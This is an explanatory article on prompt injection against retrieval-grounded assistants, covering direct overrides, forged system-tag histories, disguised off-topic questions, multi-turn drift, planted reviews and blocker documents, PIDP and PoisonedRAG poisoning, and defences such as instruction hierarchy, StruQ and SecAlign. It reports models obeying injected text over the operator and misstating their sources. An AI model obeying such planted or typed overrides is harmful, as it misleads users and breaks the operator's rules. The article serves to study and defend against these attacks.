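# Prompt injection against retrieval-grounded assistants: how grounding is bypassed so that a model answers from memory

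## How a retrieval-grounded assistant works and what it means to bypass grounding

A retrieval-grounded assistant, or grounded assistant, is a language model that receives passages of text along with each question and should answer from those passages. Shops put these assistants on their help pages, and firms use them to search their own manuals and contracts. The operator (the company or person who deploys the assistant) chooses the documents and writes the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before any conversation). The system prompt often includes a documents-only instruction, an order to answer only from the passages and to decline when they don't contain the answer.

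Training on a huge body of text also stores facts in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers call this knowledge parametric memory, or model memory in plainer terms. A grounding bypass is an adversarial input that makes the assistant answer from model memory despite the instruction to use only the documents. The reader then wrongly assumes that the answer is based on the operator's documents.

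Suppose a shop's returns page gives customers 30 days to send goods back. The language model behind the shop's assistant was trained on text about many shops and learned 14 days as the typical limit. A customer asks the assistant how long she has to return a pair of shoes.

### From question to answer

Before anyone asks anything, the operator cuts the documents into short passages. When the question comes in, a search program called a retriever compares it with every passage and keeps the k best matches. Some retrievers score the words that question and passage share. Others, called dense retrievers, turn the question and each passage into a list of numbers (a vector) and score the pair by multiplying the two lists together:

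sim(q, d) ∝ **q** · **d**

Here q is the question, d is a passage, and the bold letters are their vectors. A high product means that the two texts are probably about the same thing, but the passage may not answer the question. Typically, k is five or ten. If the shop uses three, the retriever returns the paragraph with the 30-day rule, one on exchanges and one on printing a shipping label.

Next, an ordinary program pastes the pieces into a single prompt. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) shows a typical layout from its experiments. It begins with an instruction to extract the answer from one of the documents, or to reply "NO-RES" if none contains it. The documents follow in order of increasing similarity to the question, which comes last, so the best match is right before it.

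Then the model generates a reply. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write the whole process in one line:

r = G(i + D_k + q)

G is the language model, i the instruction, D_k the k retrieved passages, q the question and r the response. The plus signs stand for joining text to text. Without retrieval the line shrinks to

r = G(i' + q)

where i' is some other instruction, since there are no documents for it to mention.

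Compare the two lines and look for model memory. It has no letter of its own in either, because it sits inside G, and G is the same in both. Taking D_k away leaves the model with nothing but memory to answer from. Putting D_k in doesn't take memory out. This is easier to see one step down, where the model produces its reply a token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each token comes from a probability distribution

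p_θ(y_t | i, D_k, q, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

in which y_t is the next token, everything to the right of the bar is the text so far, and θ stands for the parameters. The passages are one input among several. The parameters are involved in every token, including the ones that spell out "30 days" from the returns page.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which named the technique, describes a system designed to combine two kinds of memory. The parametric memory was the parameters of a 400-million-parameter text generator, and the non-parametric memory was an index of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words. The system differed slightly from the line above because the generator took the passages one at a time, and the system then averaged the results, weighting each by how well its passage had matched. It simply concatenated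 the question and each passage, and operators still do much the same.

That design didn't instruct the generator to stick to the retrieved passages, and Lewis and colleagues saw its ability to go beyond them as an advantage. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that can only copy a span out of a passage would have scored zero on these.

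The system also mixed retrieved text and memory within a single sentence. It was writing a quiz clue that named two Hemingway novels, and the passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* strongly influenced the start of that title but hardly affected the rest. When the team gave the words "The Sun" to a version of the generator without retrieval, it completed the title, which showed that the model could finish from memory what a document had led it to start.

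The original design combines retrieved documents with the model's memory, and it was not built to limit answers to the documents. A company that adopts this design tries to add that limit with a written instruction to the model.

### Why the instruction does not bind

That sentence has no special standing inside the model. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes system instructions, user questions, retrieved content and the model's own earlier output as reaching the model in one continuous stream of tokens. Developers divide the stream with role tags, which label each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user or an outside tool. The tags are also meant to carry authority, so that the system prompt outranks the user and outside content informs the model without commanding it. But the tags are themselves tokens in the stream, and the model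 learns how to treat them only through training.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that inside a language model there is no "data" and there are no "instructions", only the next token. An instruction therefore works by making some continuations likelier than others. In the shop example, adding "answer only from the documents" to the prompt makes "30 days" more probable and "14 days" less so, but nothing sets the probability of "14 days" to zero.

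An operator has no way to switch off the model's memory, and it isn't clear where such a switch would go. The parameters that hold the figure of 14 days belong to the same network that lets the model read the returns page. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a keynote lecture on her group's research, describes an attempt to trace predictions to particular neurons in the layers where earlier work had placed most of a model's knowledge. The group could remove most of those neurons without changing the predictions much. If researchers with full access to a model can't locate a fact in it, a shop that rents the model over the internet won't be able to isolate that fact.

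The instruction is still useful, because models often follow it. But they also break it when there is no attacker. An and colleagues found that models frequently added internal knowledge to their answers despite being told to rely only on the documents.

### Three failures and four outcomes

"The assistant answered from memory" can describe three quite different events at the shop.

In one case, the retrieved 30-day rule is in the prompt, but the assistant answers from memory and tells the customer that she has 14 days. Augenstein reports that models often ignore a passage when it conflicts with what they learned in training. Her group sorted facts into static ones, ones that change over time and ones that depend on the speaker's viewpoint, then gave models passages that contradicted their memory. The passages changed the models' answers about static facts more readily than their answers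 about facts that change regularly. Return periods differ between shops and can change with new management, so a retrieved passage is probably less likely to correct the model's answer about them, if the pattern extends to shop policies. The group also found that models ignored passages from realistic searches less often than passages researchers had written to provoke a conflict, so tests with written passages may overstate how common the problem is.

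The assistant may also answer from memory when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. Suppose another customer asks about returning clearance goods, and none of the three passages mentions clearance. The documents-only instruction calls for abstention, which means declining to answer because the retrieved passages don't contain the answer, but the assistant answers "14 days" from memory. The shop may never have written a page on clearance, or the retriever may have ranked that page fourth when k was three. The model can't distinguish these cases because it receives only D_k, but the operator should, because the first calls for a new page and the second for a better search.

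Another customer asks the shop's assistant to write a toast for his brother's wedding, and it writes a good one. No retrieved passage could support the toast, but the problem is scope rather than accuracy. The assistant has done a task the operator never offered, at the shop's expense and under the shop's name.

The distinction matters when interpreting tests, because a model that writes wedding toasts on request may still follow the retrieved page on return periods. Counting off-topic replies therefore shows little about whether a model answers from memory when the relevant page is in its prompt. A fix for one failure can also leave the others in place. For example, blocking every question that isn't about shopping would stop the toasts but wouldn't help the woman with the shoes.

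For questions that do fall within the assistant's job, four outcomes cover most of what can happen.

| Outcome | At the shop | Does the documents-only instruction permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supported answer | "30 days" for the shoes, as on the returns page | Yes |
| Abstention | "I can't find a rule for clearance goods" | Yes, if the passages lack the answer |
| Correct memory answer | "14 days" for clearance goods, which happens to be the shop's rule, though no document in the collection states it | No |
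| Wrong memory answer | "14 days" for the shoes | No |

A memory answer is one whose content comes from the model's memory and which the retrieved passages do not support. The definition includes lack of support because an outsider can check whether the passages support an answer, but usually can't tell where the answer came from. For example, if the model had learned in training that 30 days was the typical figure, its answer about the shoes would match the returns page, and nobody comparing the two could tell whether it came from memory or from the page.

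The assistant's own account of its sources doesn't establish whether it answered from the documents either. Cuconasu and colleagues asked a chat model who played the Penguin in the television series *Batman*, and gave it a passage that named Burgess Meredith. The model replied that, based on the provided documents, the answer was Danny DeVito. The same passage mentioned DeVito in connection with the film, so the model probably misread it rather than answering from memory. Still, the model generated the phrase "based on the provided documents" by the same next-token process as the wrong name that followed.

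A wrong answer from memory can make a customer rush to post her shoes on day ten, or give up on day twenty when she still had time. A correct answer from memory shouldn't count as a success either, because the assistant has no source for it. In the clearance goods example, the shop's rule really is 14 days, but it is written on a sign by the till and in none of the documents. The assistant says 14 and is right by luck. A customer who asks where the rule is written will get either no reference or an invented one. One reason Lewis and colleagues gave for adding retrieval was that a model on its own can't straightforwardly show where its answer came from.

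An answer from memory is also hard to revise. If the shop cuts the clearance period from 14 days to seven, the assistant will still say 14, so a correct answer becomes wrong even though nothing in the system has changed. An answer based on the returns page would have changed as soon as someone edited the page. Someone at the shop also read and approved that page, but nobody there approved the model's training data.

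Answering from memory is worse in a grounded assistant than in an ordinary chatbot, where people apply whatever suspicion of chatbots they have learned. In a grounded assistant, users can trust the answer because they assume it came from the documents, even though the model never used them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, point out that models which cite sources may lead users to rely too heavily on their accuracy. Each time an answer from memory happens to be correct, users have more reason to believe the next one.

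### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

All of these failures can happen by accident. In a grounding bypass, someone causes them deliberately through prompt injection, a family of attacks that was named in September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, was told to translate a text that was itself an instruction to do something else. GPT-3 followed the instruction in the text. It still did so after Goodside added a warning to the original instruction that the text might contain tricks and that the model must keep translating.

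Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the term "prompt injection" a day after Goodside's post. He took it from SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a program pastes a visitor's input into a command and the input contains a command of its own. Database programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never reads the input as a command. Willison wanted the same separation in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. In April 2023 he added that this looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures. David C now thinks the SQL comparison is harmful because it encourages developers to expect an equally reliable fix.

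Academic work followed within weeks. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) showed that simple handwritten inputs could misdirect GPT-3. They distinguished goal hijacking, which replaces the developer's task, from prompt leaking, which gets the model to reveal its instructions. Grounding bypass is closer to goal hijacking, but it can change the source of the answer without changing the task of answering the customer's question.

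Until 2023, most people assumed that the attacker was the person typing. That kind of attack is called direct prompt injection. At the shop, a customer writes a message that leads the assistant to treat the documents-only instruction as no longer in force, so it answers from memory. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into a web page, email or file that the assistant's retriever may later fetch. For example, the shop's collection might include a supplier's product description with a line telling any AI system that reads it to disregard the other documents. A customer who asks an honest question about her shoes doesn't know the line exists.

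Direct and indirect injection harm different people. With direct injection, the attacker knows he tampered with the conversation, so the answer doesn't fool him. The harm falls on the operator, whose assistant has said something the shop never approved, or on a third person who sees a screenshot. With indirect injection, the victim is an ordinary user. The distinction isn't always clear. Greshake and colleagues mention a trick in which someone copies text from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot, so the user submits an injected instruction that somebody else wrote.

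Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, which is getting a model past its maker's restrictions on content. A grounding bypass need not involve any content the maker forbids. For example, an attacker who gets a shop's assistant to say from memory that returns typically take 14 days has only broken the shop's rule that the assistant must answer from retrieved documents.

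The other term is poisoning, which means planting documents in the collection so that the retriever selects them and they change the answer. Suppose someone plants a fake returns page that gives customers 90 days. The assistant retrieves the page and tells the customer 90 days, which is false even though the assistant followed its instruction to use only the documents. In a grounding bypass, the assistant departs from the documents, which may be accurate. Comparing the answer with the retrieved passages would therefore reveal a bypass but not poisoning. An and colleagues separate the two by assuming a secured collection, which no attacker can write to, and then asking what still goes wrong.

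Poisoning and indirect injection can both arrive in a planted document. The difference is that poisoning supplies a false fact, while indirect injection supplies an instruction. A single planted line can do both, such as one that orders the assistant to say "90 days".

### Where the repair belongs

Researchers and engineers hold four main views about what to do. Some see grounding bypass as a problem of authority. They would train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions prevail when they conflict, so that neither a customer nor a supplier's web page can cancel the operator's order. Others attribute the problem to the model's tendency to answer from memory, and want greater faithfulness, the degree to which an answer follows the retrieved passages whether or not they are true. A third group, close to David C's preference for safeguards that don't depend on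 a language model, would enforce grounding from outside the model, for instance with a groundedness check, a separate test of whether the passages support each claim in a finished answer. A fourth group would use the model's memory to check the documents, since an assistant that repeats whatever it retrieves will also repeat the fake page with the 90 days.

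## How adversarial input moves an assistant from documents to memory

In r = G(i + D_k + q), an attacker can normally add text in two places. A customer writes the question q, and anyone who can get a page into the shop's collection may have part of it retrieved into D_k. The operator's instruction i usually stays in the prompt word for word, but the added text makes a different reply more likely.

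When a customer asks how long she has to return her shoes, an assistant can answer "30 days" from the returns page, abstain, or answer "14 days" from memory. A grounding bypass has to make the answer from memory more likely than the other two. If the returns page is in the prompt, the main alternative is "30 days". If the page is missing, the main alternative is abstaining, so an attacker who hides the page still has to make the assistant more likely to answer from memory than to abstain.

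The table sorts the known patterns by the stage at which they act. Few of the experiments behind them counted how often the model answered from memory. Most counted a related behavior, such as off-topic coding or refusals, so the last column shows which effects were measured and which are inferred.

| Stage | Pattern | What the attacker controls | Failure it causes | Evidence for memory answers |
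|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Replacing the operator's instruction | One message | Any of the three | Inferred from tests of off-policy behaviour |
| Customer's message | Claiming a role or authority | One message, sometimes the conversation record | Any of the three | Inferred from tests of off-topic tasks |
| Customer's message | Disguising a general-knowledge question as permitted work | One message | Answer outside the assistant's scope | Measured, but without retrieved passages |
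| Customer's message | Embedding a false premise | One message | Memory answer despite a relevant passage | Inferred from how models generate text |
| Customer's message | Drifting over several turns | Several messages | Answer outside the scope, possibly the others | Measured, but without retrieved passages |
| Search | Wording a question so that the search misses | One message | Memory answer where the passages lack one | Measured for one model without an attacker; it always abstained |
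| Documents | Declaring the sources invalid | One document | Memory answer despite a relevant passage | Inferred from tests that counted refusals |
| Documents | Displacing useful passages | Several documents | Memory answer where the passages lack one | Displacement measured, memory answers inferred |

### In the customer's message

The most direct attack replaces the operator's instruction. A customer asks about shoes and adds text that cancels the documents-only instruction and substitutes another, such as permission to use general knowledge. *Intuitive or Dependent?* (2023), a study of how models handle conflicting prompts, gives models a similar permission for research purposes, with wording that lets them disregard a passage if they are confident enough without it. An operator could put that wording in the system prompt to make the assistant less strict, but the same wording in a customer's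 message is an attack, and only the role tag around the text distinguishes the two cases.

Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, attribute the success of such overrides to models' tendency to follow the most recent imperative. The customer's question usually comes last in the prompt, so an override placed there is the most recent instruction. It can cause all three failures because it can cancel the instructions to stick to the passages, to abstain and to stay within scope all at once. It is harder to tell whether overrides produce answers from memory in particular, because Ahmed and colleagues count any measurable departure from the assistant's persona or policy as a success. An answer of "14 days" would count, but so would a reply in a different voice.

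Another attacker claims authority rather than targeting the instruction, posing as the shop's manager, a developer or the system itself. In an ordinary message, the claim is still inside the user's role tag. It can work anyway, probably because text written like a system prompt resembles the training examples in which obeying was correct.

Some websites also let the attacker forge the system tag. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 third-party plugins that put chatbots on more than 10,000 public websites. Most of the plugins communicate over HTTP, which keeps no record of earlier messages. Eight of them therefore store the conversation in the visitor's browser and send it back with each new message, without checking whether anyone has changed it. A visitor can edit that record and insert a message under the system tag.

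Forged histories made attacks three to eight times as effective at getting the chatbots to do unintended things, such as write computer code. But code from a shop assistant, like the wedding toast, is outside its assigned task, so the result doesn't show whether the same forgery would change an answer from "30 days" to "14 days".

A subtler message presents a general-knowledge question as part of the assistant's permitted job, without challenging the instruction. For example, someone who wants the shop's assistant to name the capital of Australia might describe a parcel that needs a routing label, offer four cities as possible labels, and make the capital the correct one. An assistant that judges scope by appearance will answer because the message looks like shop business.

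In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested this on 21 assistants, each with a system prompt that defined its job and listed what it must refuse. They took multiple-choice exam questions from unrelated fields and had a language model rewrite each one as a detailed scenario from the assistant's line of work, with the answer options recast as categories or ticket types. A second model checked that the rewriting had preserved each question. The largest Qwen-3 model refused 99% of the exam questions in their original form and 29% of the rewritten versions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99% of both.

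These assistants had no retrieved passages, so they answered the exam questions from memory. The test is therefore unusually direct evidence that assistants can answer from memory, though only for questions outside their job. Disguising the questions also seems to have made the answers worse. Llama 3.3 got 83.5% of the original questions right and 71.3% of the versions rewritten for a bank's assistant.

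The results don't separate the effect of the disguise from that of a claim of authority, because the recipe for rewriting questions also called for pressure on the assistant not to refuse, for example by presenting the exchange as a compliance test. Lengthening the system prompt from one paragraph to six raised Mistral's refusals of disguised questions from 7% to 84%, but raised Llama 3.3's only from under 1% to 5%.

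A false premise is even harder to notice. Suppose a customer asks whether Sundays count towards her 14-day return period, when the period isn't 14 days. She hasn't asked how long it is, so a reply about Sundays that accepts the 14 days would sound natural. Her question puts 14 days, the figure in the model's memory, into the prompt just before the reply. This makes the model more likely to repeat it, even though the returns page is also in the prompt.

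If the customer had written "90 days" and the assistant had accepted it, the answer would have been unsupported, but the number would have come from her and not from the model's memory. A false premise causes a bypass only when it agrees with something the model already learned, or when it discredits the documents and leaves the model to answer from memory. Ahmed and colleagues' classification, which sorts attacks by the instructions they carry, doesn't include this pattern, and neither do the tests in *OffTopicEval*. The case for it rests on how each token depends on the text before it.

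Drift spreads the work over several messages. In a conversation the line becomes

r = G(i + h + D_k + q)

where h is everything said so far, including the assistant's own replies. One answer that breaks the rules becomes part of the text that the model continues next time. Lei and colleagues tested this on a human-resources assistant by first giving each model a disguised question that it had previously accepted. Llama 3.3's refusals of other disguised questions then fell from 69% to 3%, and its refusals of plain off-topic questions fell from nearly 100% to 53%. The damage wasn't uniform. Gemma's refusals of plain questions rose slightly, while its refusals of disguised ones fell from 74% to 23%.

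Innocent turns had a weaker effect. The team put ordinary banking questions before an off-topic one, and most of the models refused the off-topic question a little less often as the number of banking questions grew, though Qwen-3 hardly changed. In a grounded assistant, drift could also weaken retrieval. "And what about sandals?" gives a retriever little to match against the returns page, unless the operator's software first rewrites it as a complete question. The tests had no retriever, so this effect on retrieval is an inference.

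### At the search step

A customer can also keep the returns page out of the prompt with a message that contains no instructions or false statements. The retriever compares passages with her whole message, so a second topic or a long digression can push the page out of the top k results.

Text added to a query can change most of what a search returns. In *PIDP-Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) appended an unrelated question to each user's query and planted five passages about the appended question. On Natural Questions, the planted passages filled about 99% of the retriever's five places, so almost none of the passages the model received were about the user's real question. On MS MARCO, a set of web searches, they filled about 84%. Each planted passage opened with the appended question, which made it an unusually good match. A customer who merely rambles would therefore probably affect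 the search less.

With the page gone, the model can either abstain or answer from memory. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports a direct test in which a model received three true but irrelevant passages and an instruction to answer only from the context. The model abstained in all 147 runs, although it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly when given no passages. The comparison is slightly uneven because the runs without passages needed different wording, since an instruction to use only the context makes no sense when there is none.

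Real searches produced the same behaviour. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages, but with the retrieved ones it replied that it didn't have enough information. An attacker who makes this model's search miss therefore gets an abstention instead of an answer from memory. The evidence is limited, because it covers only one model and questions about famous people and things, and An and colleagues found that other models added internal knowledge under a similar instruction. Still, the result suggests that an attacker may need both a missed search and a way to cancel the instruction to abstain.

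### In the documents

A planted document reaches customers who have done nothing unusual. Fifteen of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined can scrape a website to build the chatbot's document collection, and they don't separate the shop's own text from what visitors write. In a manual audit of randomly chosen shopping sites, the team found that about 13% had already exposed their chatbots to outsiders' text. An attacker could target such a shop's chatbot just by posting a customer review.

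One kind of planted text says that the model's sources are invalid. The review might state that the shop has withdrawn its returns pages and that general knowledge is now the better guide. Text like this can work as an order, like an override in the customer's message. It can also work as a plain statement, in which case the documents-only instruction helps the attacker. A model that treats every retrieved passage as authoritative has no obvious reason to reject one that says the others are invalid, so it concludes that it should stop following the documents.

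This pattern would make the assistant answer from memory even with the correct page in its context. The nearest measurements come from work on refusals, where a planted instruction to ignore the other passages often succeeded. Poisoning can look similar, but it pulls the model towards a document and away from its memory. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) planted passages that name the correct answer, deny it and supply a false one.

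Planted passages can also displace useful ones by outranking them. The attacker needs enough of them to fill most of the k retrieval places. Wang and colleagues compared their attack with an older one, PoisonedRAG, which plants five passages written for a question known in advance. When k was five and the question was unaltered, PoisonedRAG's passages took about 96% of the places on Natural Questions and 88% on MS MARCO.

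That shows displacement is practical, but those passages contained false answers for the model to repeat. To bypass grounding, an attacker would need passages that match the question but don't answer it, such as five paragraphs about returns that never mention a number of days. The model would then be in the same position as after a missed search, and the model in *In RAG We Trust?* would presumably abstain.

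### One question by two routes

The question about the shoes can show where the operator's instruction stops controlling the assistant's answer. In a typed override, the customer sends the attacker's text along with her honest question. With a planted review, she sends only the question, and the attacker's text is already in the shop's document collection.

The retriever doesn't take i as input, so neither attack overrides the instruction at the search step. With the typed override, the retriever compares u + a with the passages, and enough of the message is about returns for it to fetch the 30-day paragraph (d₁), the paragraph on exchanges (d₂) and the one on shipping labels. With the planted review, it searches for u alone and still fetches d₁ and d₂, but it ranks the review above the paragraph on labels.

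Once the prompt is complete, the line for the typed override is

r = G(i + D_k + u + a)

and for the planted review it is

r = G(i + d₁ + d₂ + a + u).

The operator's instruction is still intact at the start of both prompts, so anyone who inspected the system prompt would find nothing wrong with it.

The switch from documents to memory happens while the model is generating its answer. The model may begin with "You have", which fits any of the figures, so the instruction i and a don't yet conflict. They conflict at the number, where i and the 30-day paragraph make "30" more likely and a makes "14" more likely. The attack succeeds if the model produces "14". The rest of the sentence will probably agree with whichever figure the model produces, because that figure is then part of the text it is continuing.

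The typed override has an advantage over the planted review because it comes last. The operator can also put retrieved text, including the review, under a role tag with little authority, but Kaya and colleagues found that most plugins don't do this. Injected text triggered unauthorised tasks in 0% to 25% of cases when a chatbot kept roles properly separate, and in 25% to 100% when it didn't.

### Blocker documents

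Some planted documents make the assistant refuse a question that it would otherwise have answered. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) call these blocker documents in *Machine Against the RAG*, and adding a single one to the collection is enough. The refusal looks ordinary and contains no claim for the reader to check. A business might use a blocker document to keep bad reviews out of an automatic summary.

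A blocker opens by repeating the target question so that the retriever will select the document, which it did more than 97% of the time. The rest of the document causes the refusal. Of the three methods the team used to write this part, the simplest was to order the assistant to ignore the other passages and give a stock refusal. Another was to have GPT-4 Turbo write a passage that would lead a reader to that refusal. One such passage described a hotel's ownership as complicated, changeable and often undisclosed, and the assistant gave no answer even though the passage contained no instruction.

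For the last method, the team searched for a string of 50 tokens. They began with a row of exclamation marks, picked a position at random, tried 32 replacements there, and asked the assistant the question with each one in place. They kept whichever string produced the reply closest in meaning to the refusal they wanted, then repeated. A search took 160 rounds on average, or roughly 5,000 queries, for one document. The attacker has to know the exact question and be able to edit the document repeatedly, but doesn't need to know which model or retriever the assistant uses.

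Instructing the model to ignore the other passages was usually the most effective way to make it claim that it had insufficient information. With one of the retrievers and questions from Natural Questions, this instruction blocked answers to between 73% and 87% of the questions that each of six small models had previously answered. Strings found by search blocked 34% to 67%, and passages written by GPT-4 Turbo blocked 20% to 53%. Strings built for one model seldom worked on another. Strings built directly against GPT-4o and two other commercial models from 2024 blocked answers to between one and three questions out of ten.

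A blocker and a bypass both stop the model from using good passages, but a blocker makes it abstain, while a bypass makes it answer from memory. Abstaining is the wrong reply, since the passages contain the answer, but it doesn't give the reader an unsourced fact. To turn a blocker into a bypass, the attacker would have to replace the instruction to refuse with one to answer from memory. Shafran and colleagues' results make it plausible that a model would obey an instruction to ignore the passages. They don't show whether it would then answer from memory, because the team counted only refusals.

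### The PIDP attack

PIDP stands for prompt injection and database poisoning, and the attack needs both. In ordinary poisoning, the attacker must guess what people will ask and plant passages to match. Wang and colleagues remove the guesswork by changing the question on its way to the assistant. They assume the attacker controls something between the user and the model, such as a compromised plugin or a server that forwards requests, and can also add a few passages to the collection.

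The attacker picks a target question S and a false answer to it. The paper's example asks who directed *Inception*, with Michael Bay as the false answer. A language model then writes several short passages that make the false answer look plausible, and the attacker puts S at the start of each. Whenever a user sends a question q, the attacker's software sends on

q′ = q ⊕ δ(S)

instead. Here ⊕ does the same job as the plus sign above, and δ(S) is a fixed addition that contains S and an order to answer it. The addition therefore does two jobs. It draws the retriever towards the planted passages, and it directs the model to the attacker's question instead of the user's.

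With five planted passages and five passages retrieved (k = 5), the false answer appeared in 96% to 100% of replies on Natural Questions across eight models, and in roughly 89% to 99% on MS MARCO. Retrieving more passages sometimes weakened the attack. On MS MARCO, one model's rate fell from 97% to 82% as k rose from five to ten. Users will probably notice the attack when the answer is unrelated to their question, such as a film director's name in reply to a question about shoes.

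PIDP doesn't bypass grounding, because the false answer comes from the retrieved passages. The experiment's prompt instructed the model to say "I don't know" if the passages lacked the answer, and a model that replied "Michael Bay" had taken the name from those passages. In the shop example, PIDP would combine the fake 90-day page with a change to the customer's question that makes sure the assistant reads the page.

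The tests without planted passages come closer to a bypass. The team sent the altered question to assistants with clean collections and used a looser measure, which counted any reply that contained the false answer or a significant word from S. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 gave such replies in 90% of cases with retrieval on and in none with it off. One Qwen model did so in only 2% of cases even with retrieval. So the altered question alone can sometimes shift both the search and the reply to the attacker's topic.

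However, neither measure isolates answers given from memory. Suppose a model followed the added instruction, found nothing useful in the passages and correctly replied "Christopher Nolan" from memory. The strict measure would record a failed attack, because the reply doesn't name Michael Bay. The looser one would count the reply as a successful attack if it mentioned *Inception*, but it would also count an abstention that repeated the title.

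## The view that grounding is a matter of whose instructions count

When the typed override or the planted review succeeds, the model follows text from a customer or a stranger instead of the shop's instruction. On one view, this is the whole problem, and the remedy is to teach the model whose instructions take priority.

This view is appealing partly because it explains attacks that arrive by different routes with a single cause. Its remedy also doesn't require the operator to predict what attackers will write, because a model that goes by the source of an instruction can disregard an override in any wording. One round of training could serve every operator, since the model learns to put the system prompt first whatever that prompt contains. The results Kaya and colleagues got by keeping text under its proper role also support this view.

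### Teaching a model the ranking

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, proposed the ranking and a way to train models to follow it. They compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full control of the machine, whoever wrote it. Their ranking goes by message type, with the developer's system message first, then the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, and finally the output of tools such as web search. Retrieved passages belong in the lowest rank with the search results.

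The ranking matters only when instructions conflict, so the model also has to recognise a conflict. Wallace and colleagues call a lower-ranked instruction aligned if it fits the goals and rules above it, and misaligned if it doesn't. Suppose a developer sets up an assistant to sell cars. If a customer asks it to speak Spanish, that instruction is aligned and the assistant should follow it. Telling it to become a gardening helper is misaligned. So is asking about the Navier–Stokes equation for fluid flow, because the question is unrelated to cars, even though it doesn't contradict the system message. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction if it can carry on without it, and refuse if it can't.

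The team used a language model to produce the training examples. For aligned instructions, they took a request with several parts, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it up. The system message might ask for a poem and the user's message for Spanish. They then trained the model to reply as if the whole request had been in the system message.

For misaligned instructions they did the reverse, adding a conflicting instruction to a prompt and training the model to give the answer it would have given without it. When no such answer made sense, they trained it to refuse. To cover web search, they trained a second language model to write instructions that would confuse the first, and inserted these into search results. The correct answer was still the one the clean results supported. The team treated every instruction in a search result as misaligned. This rule suits the shop, which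 has no reason to put instructions for its own assistant on its returns page.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version that had only the general training. Resistance to attacks rose by up to 63%, with the largest gain against attempts to extract the system message. It rose by up to 34% on kinds of attack they left out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than web browsing. General abilities were about the same, but the model refused more harmless messages that looked like attacks. None of the tests measured whether a model kept to retrieved passages.

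OpenAI has since added a rank for developers between the system message and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the whole rule in set notation. Let B₀ be every possible reply, and let C_i be the replies that the instructions at rank i allow, starting from the top. Then

B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i, if any reply satisfies both

B_i = B_(i−1), otherwise.

The shop's documents-only instruction allows only replies that the passages support, or abstentions when the passages lack the answer. If a customer asks for a reply in French, she gets "30 days" in French, because some of the allowed replies are in French. If she orders the assistant to use general knowledge instead of the documents, no reply satisfies both her and the shop, so under the rule the assistant ignores her order. The shop's instruction has already excluded "14 days", and no lower-ranked text can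 make that answer allowed again.

A model doesn't calculate these sets. Training only makes it more likely to reply as if it had, which is why the measurements matter.

### Separating instructions from data

A simpler rule, that retrieved passages may supply facts but never instructions, would be enough for the planted review. In 2022 Willison wanted separate slots for instructions and data, and Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) built an approximation in *StruQ*. Their software separates the instruction from the data with special tokens and deletes anything in the data that imitates those tokens. They then trained a model on a mix of ordinary examples and examples with an extra instruction in the data, which the correct response ignored.

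Handwritten attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against StruQ. StruQ was less effective against GCG, a method that uses access to the model's parameters to search for a string of tokens that makes an injected instruction work. StruQ reduced GCG's success rate from 97% to 58%.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, attributed the persistently high rate to StruQ's training, which makes the right response more probable but doesn't directly make the wrong one less probable. A model can produce a vast number of replies, so raising the probability of one has little effect on any other in particular.

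Their remedy was preference training, which shows the model a good and a bad response to the same prompt. In one example, the instruction asks for a computer program, and the data describes the program but ends with a stray question about dinosaurs. The good response is the program, and the bad one answers the question about dinosaurs. Nobody has to write these examples by hand, because the team pasted an instruction from one existing example into the data of another, and both already had answers.

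Write x for the prompt, y_w for the good response and y_l for the bad one. Training then minimises

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began. The loss L falls when the good response becomes more likely relative to the bad one, so training adjusts the probabilities of both.

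SecAlign reduced the success of handwritten attacks to zero. The table gives results for attacks that search for an effective string. *SecAlign* reports results for the most successful of three search methods, while the other rows give results for GCG alone.

| Model under attack | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 97% | 58% | not tested | not tested | *StruQ* |
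| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% | not tested | *SecAlign* |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% | not tested | *SecAlign* |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 87% | not tested | 29% | 21% | *Meta-SecAlign* |
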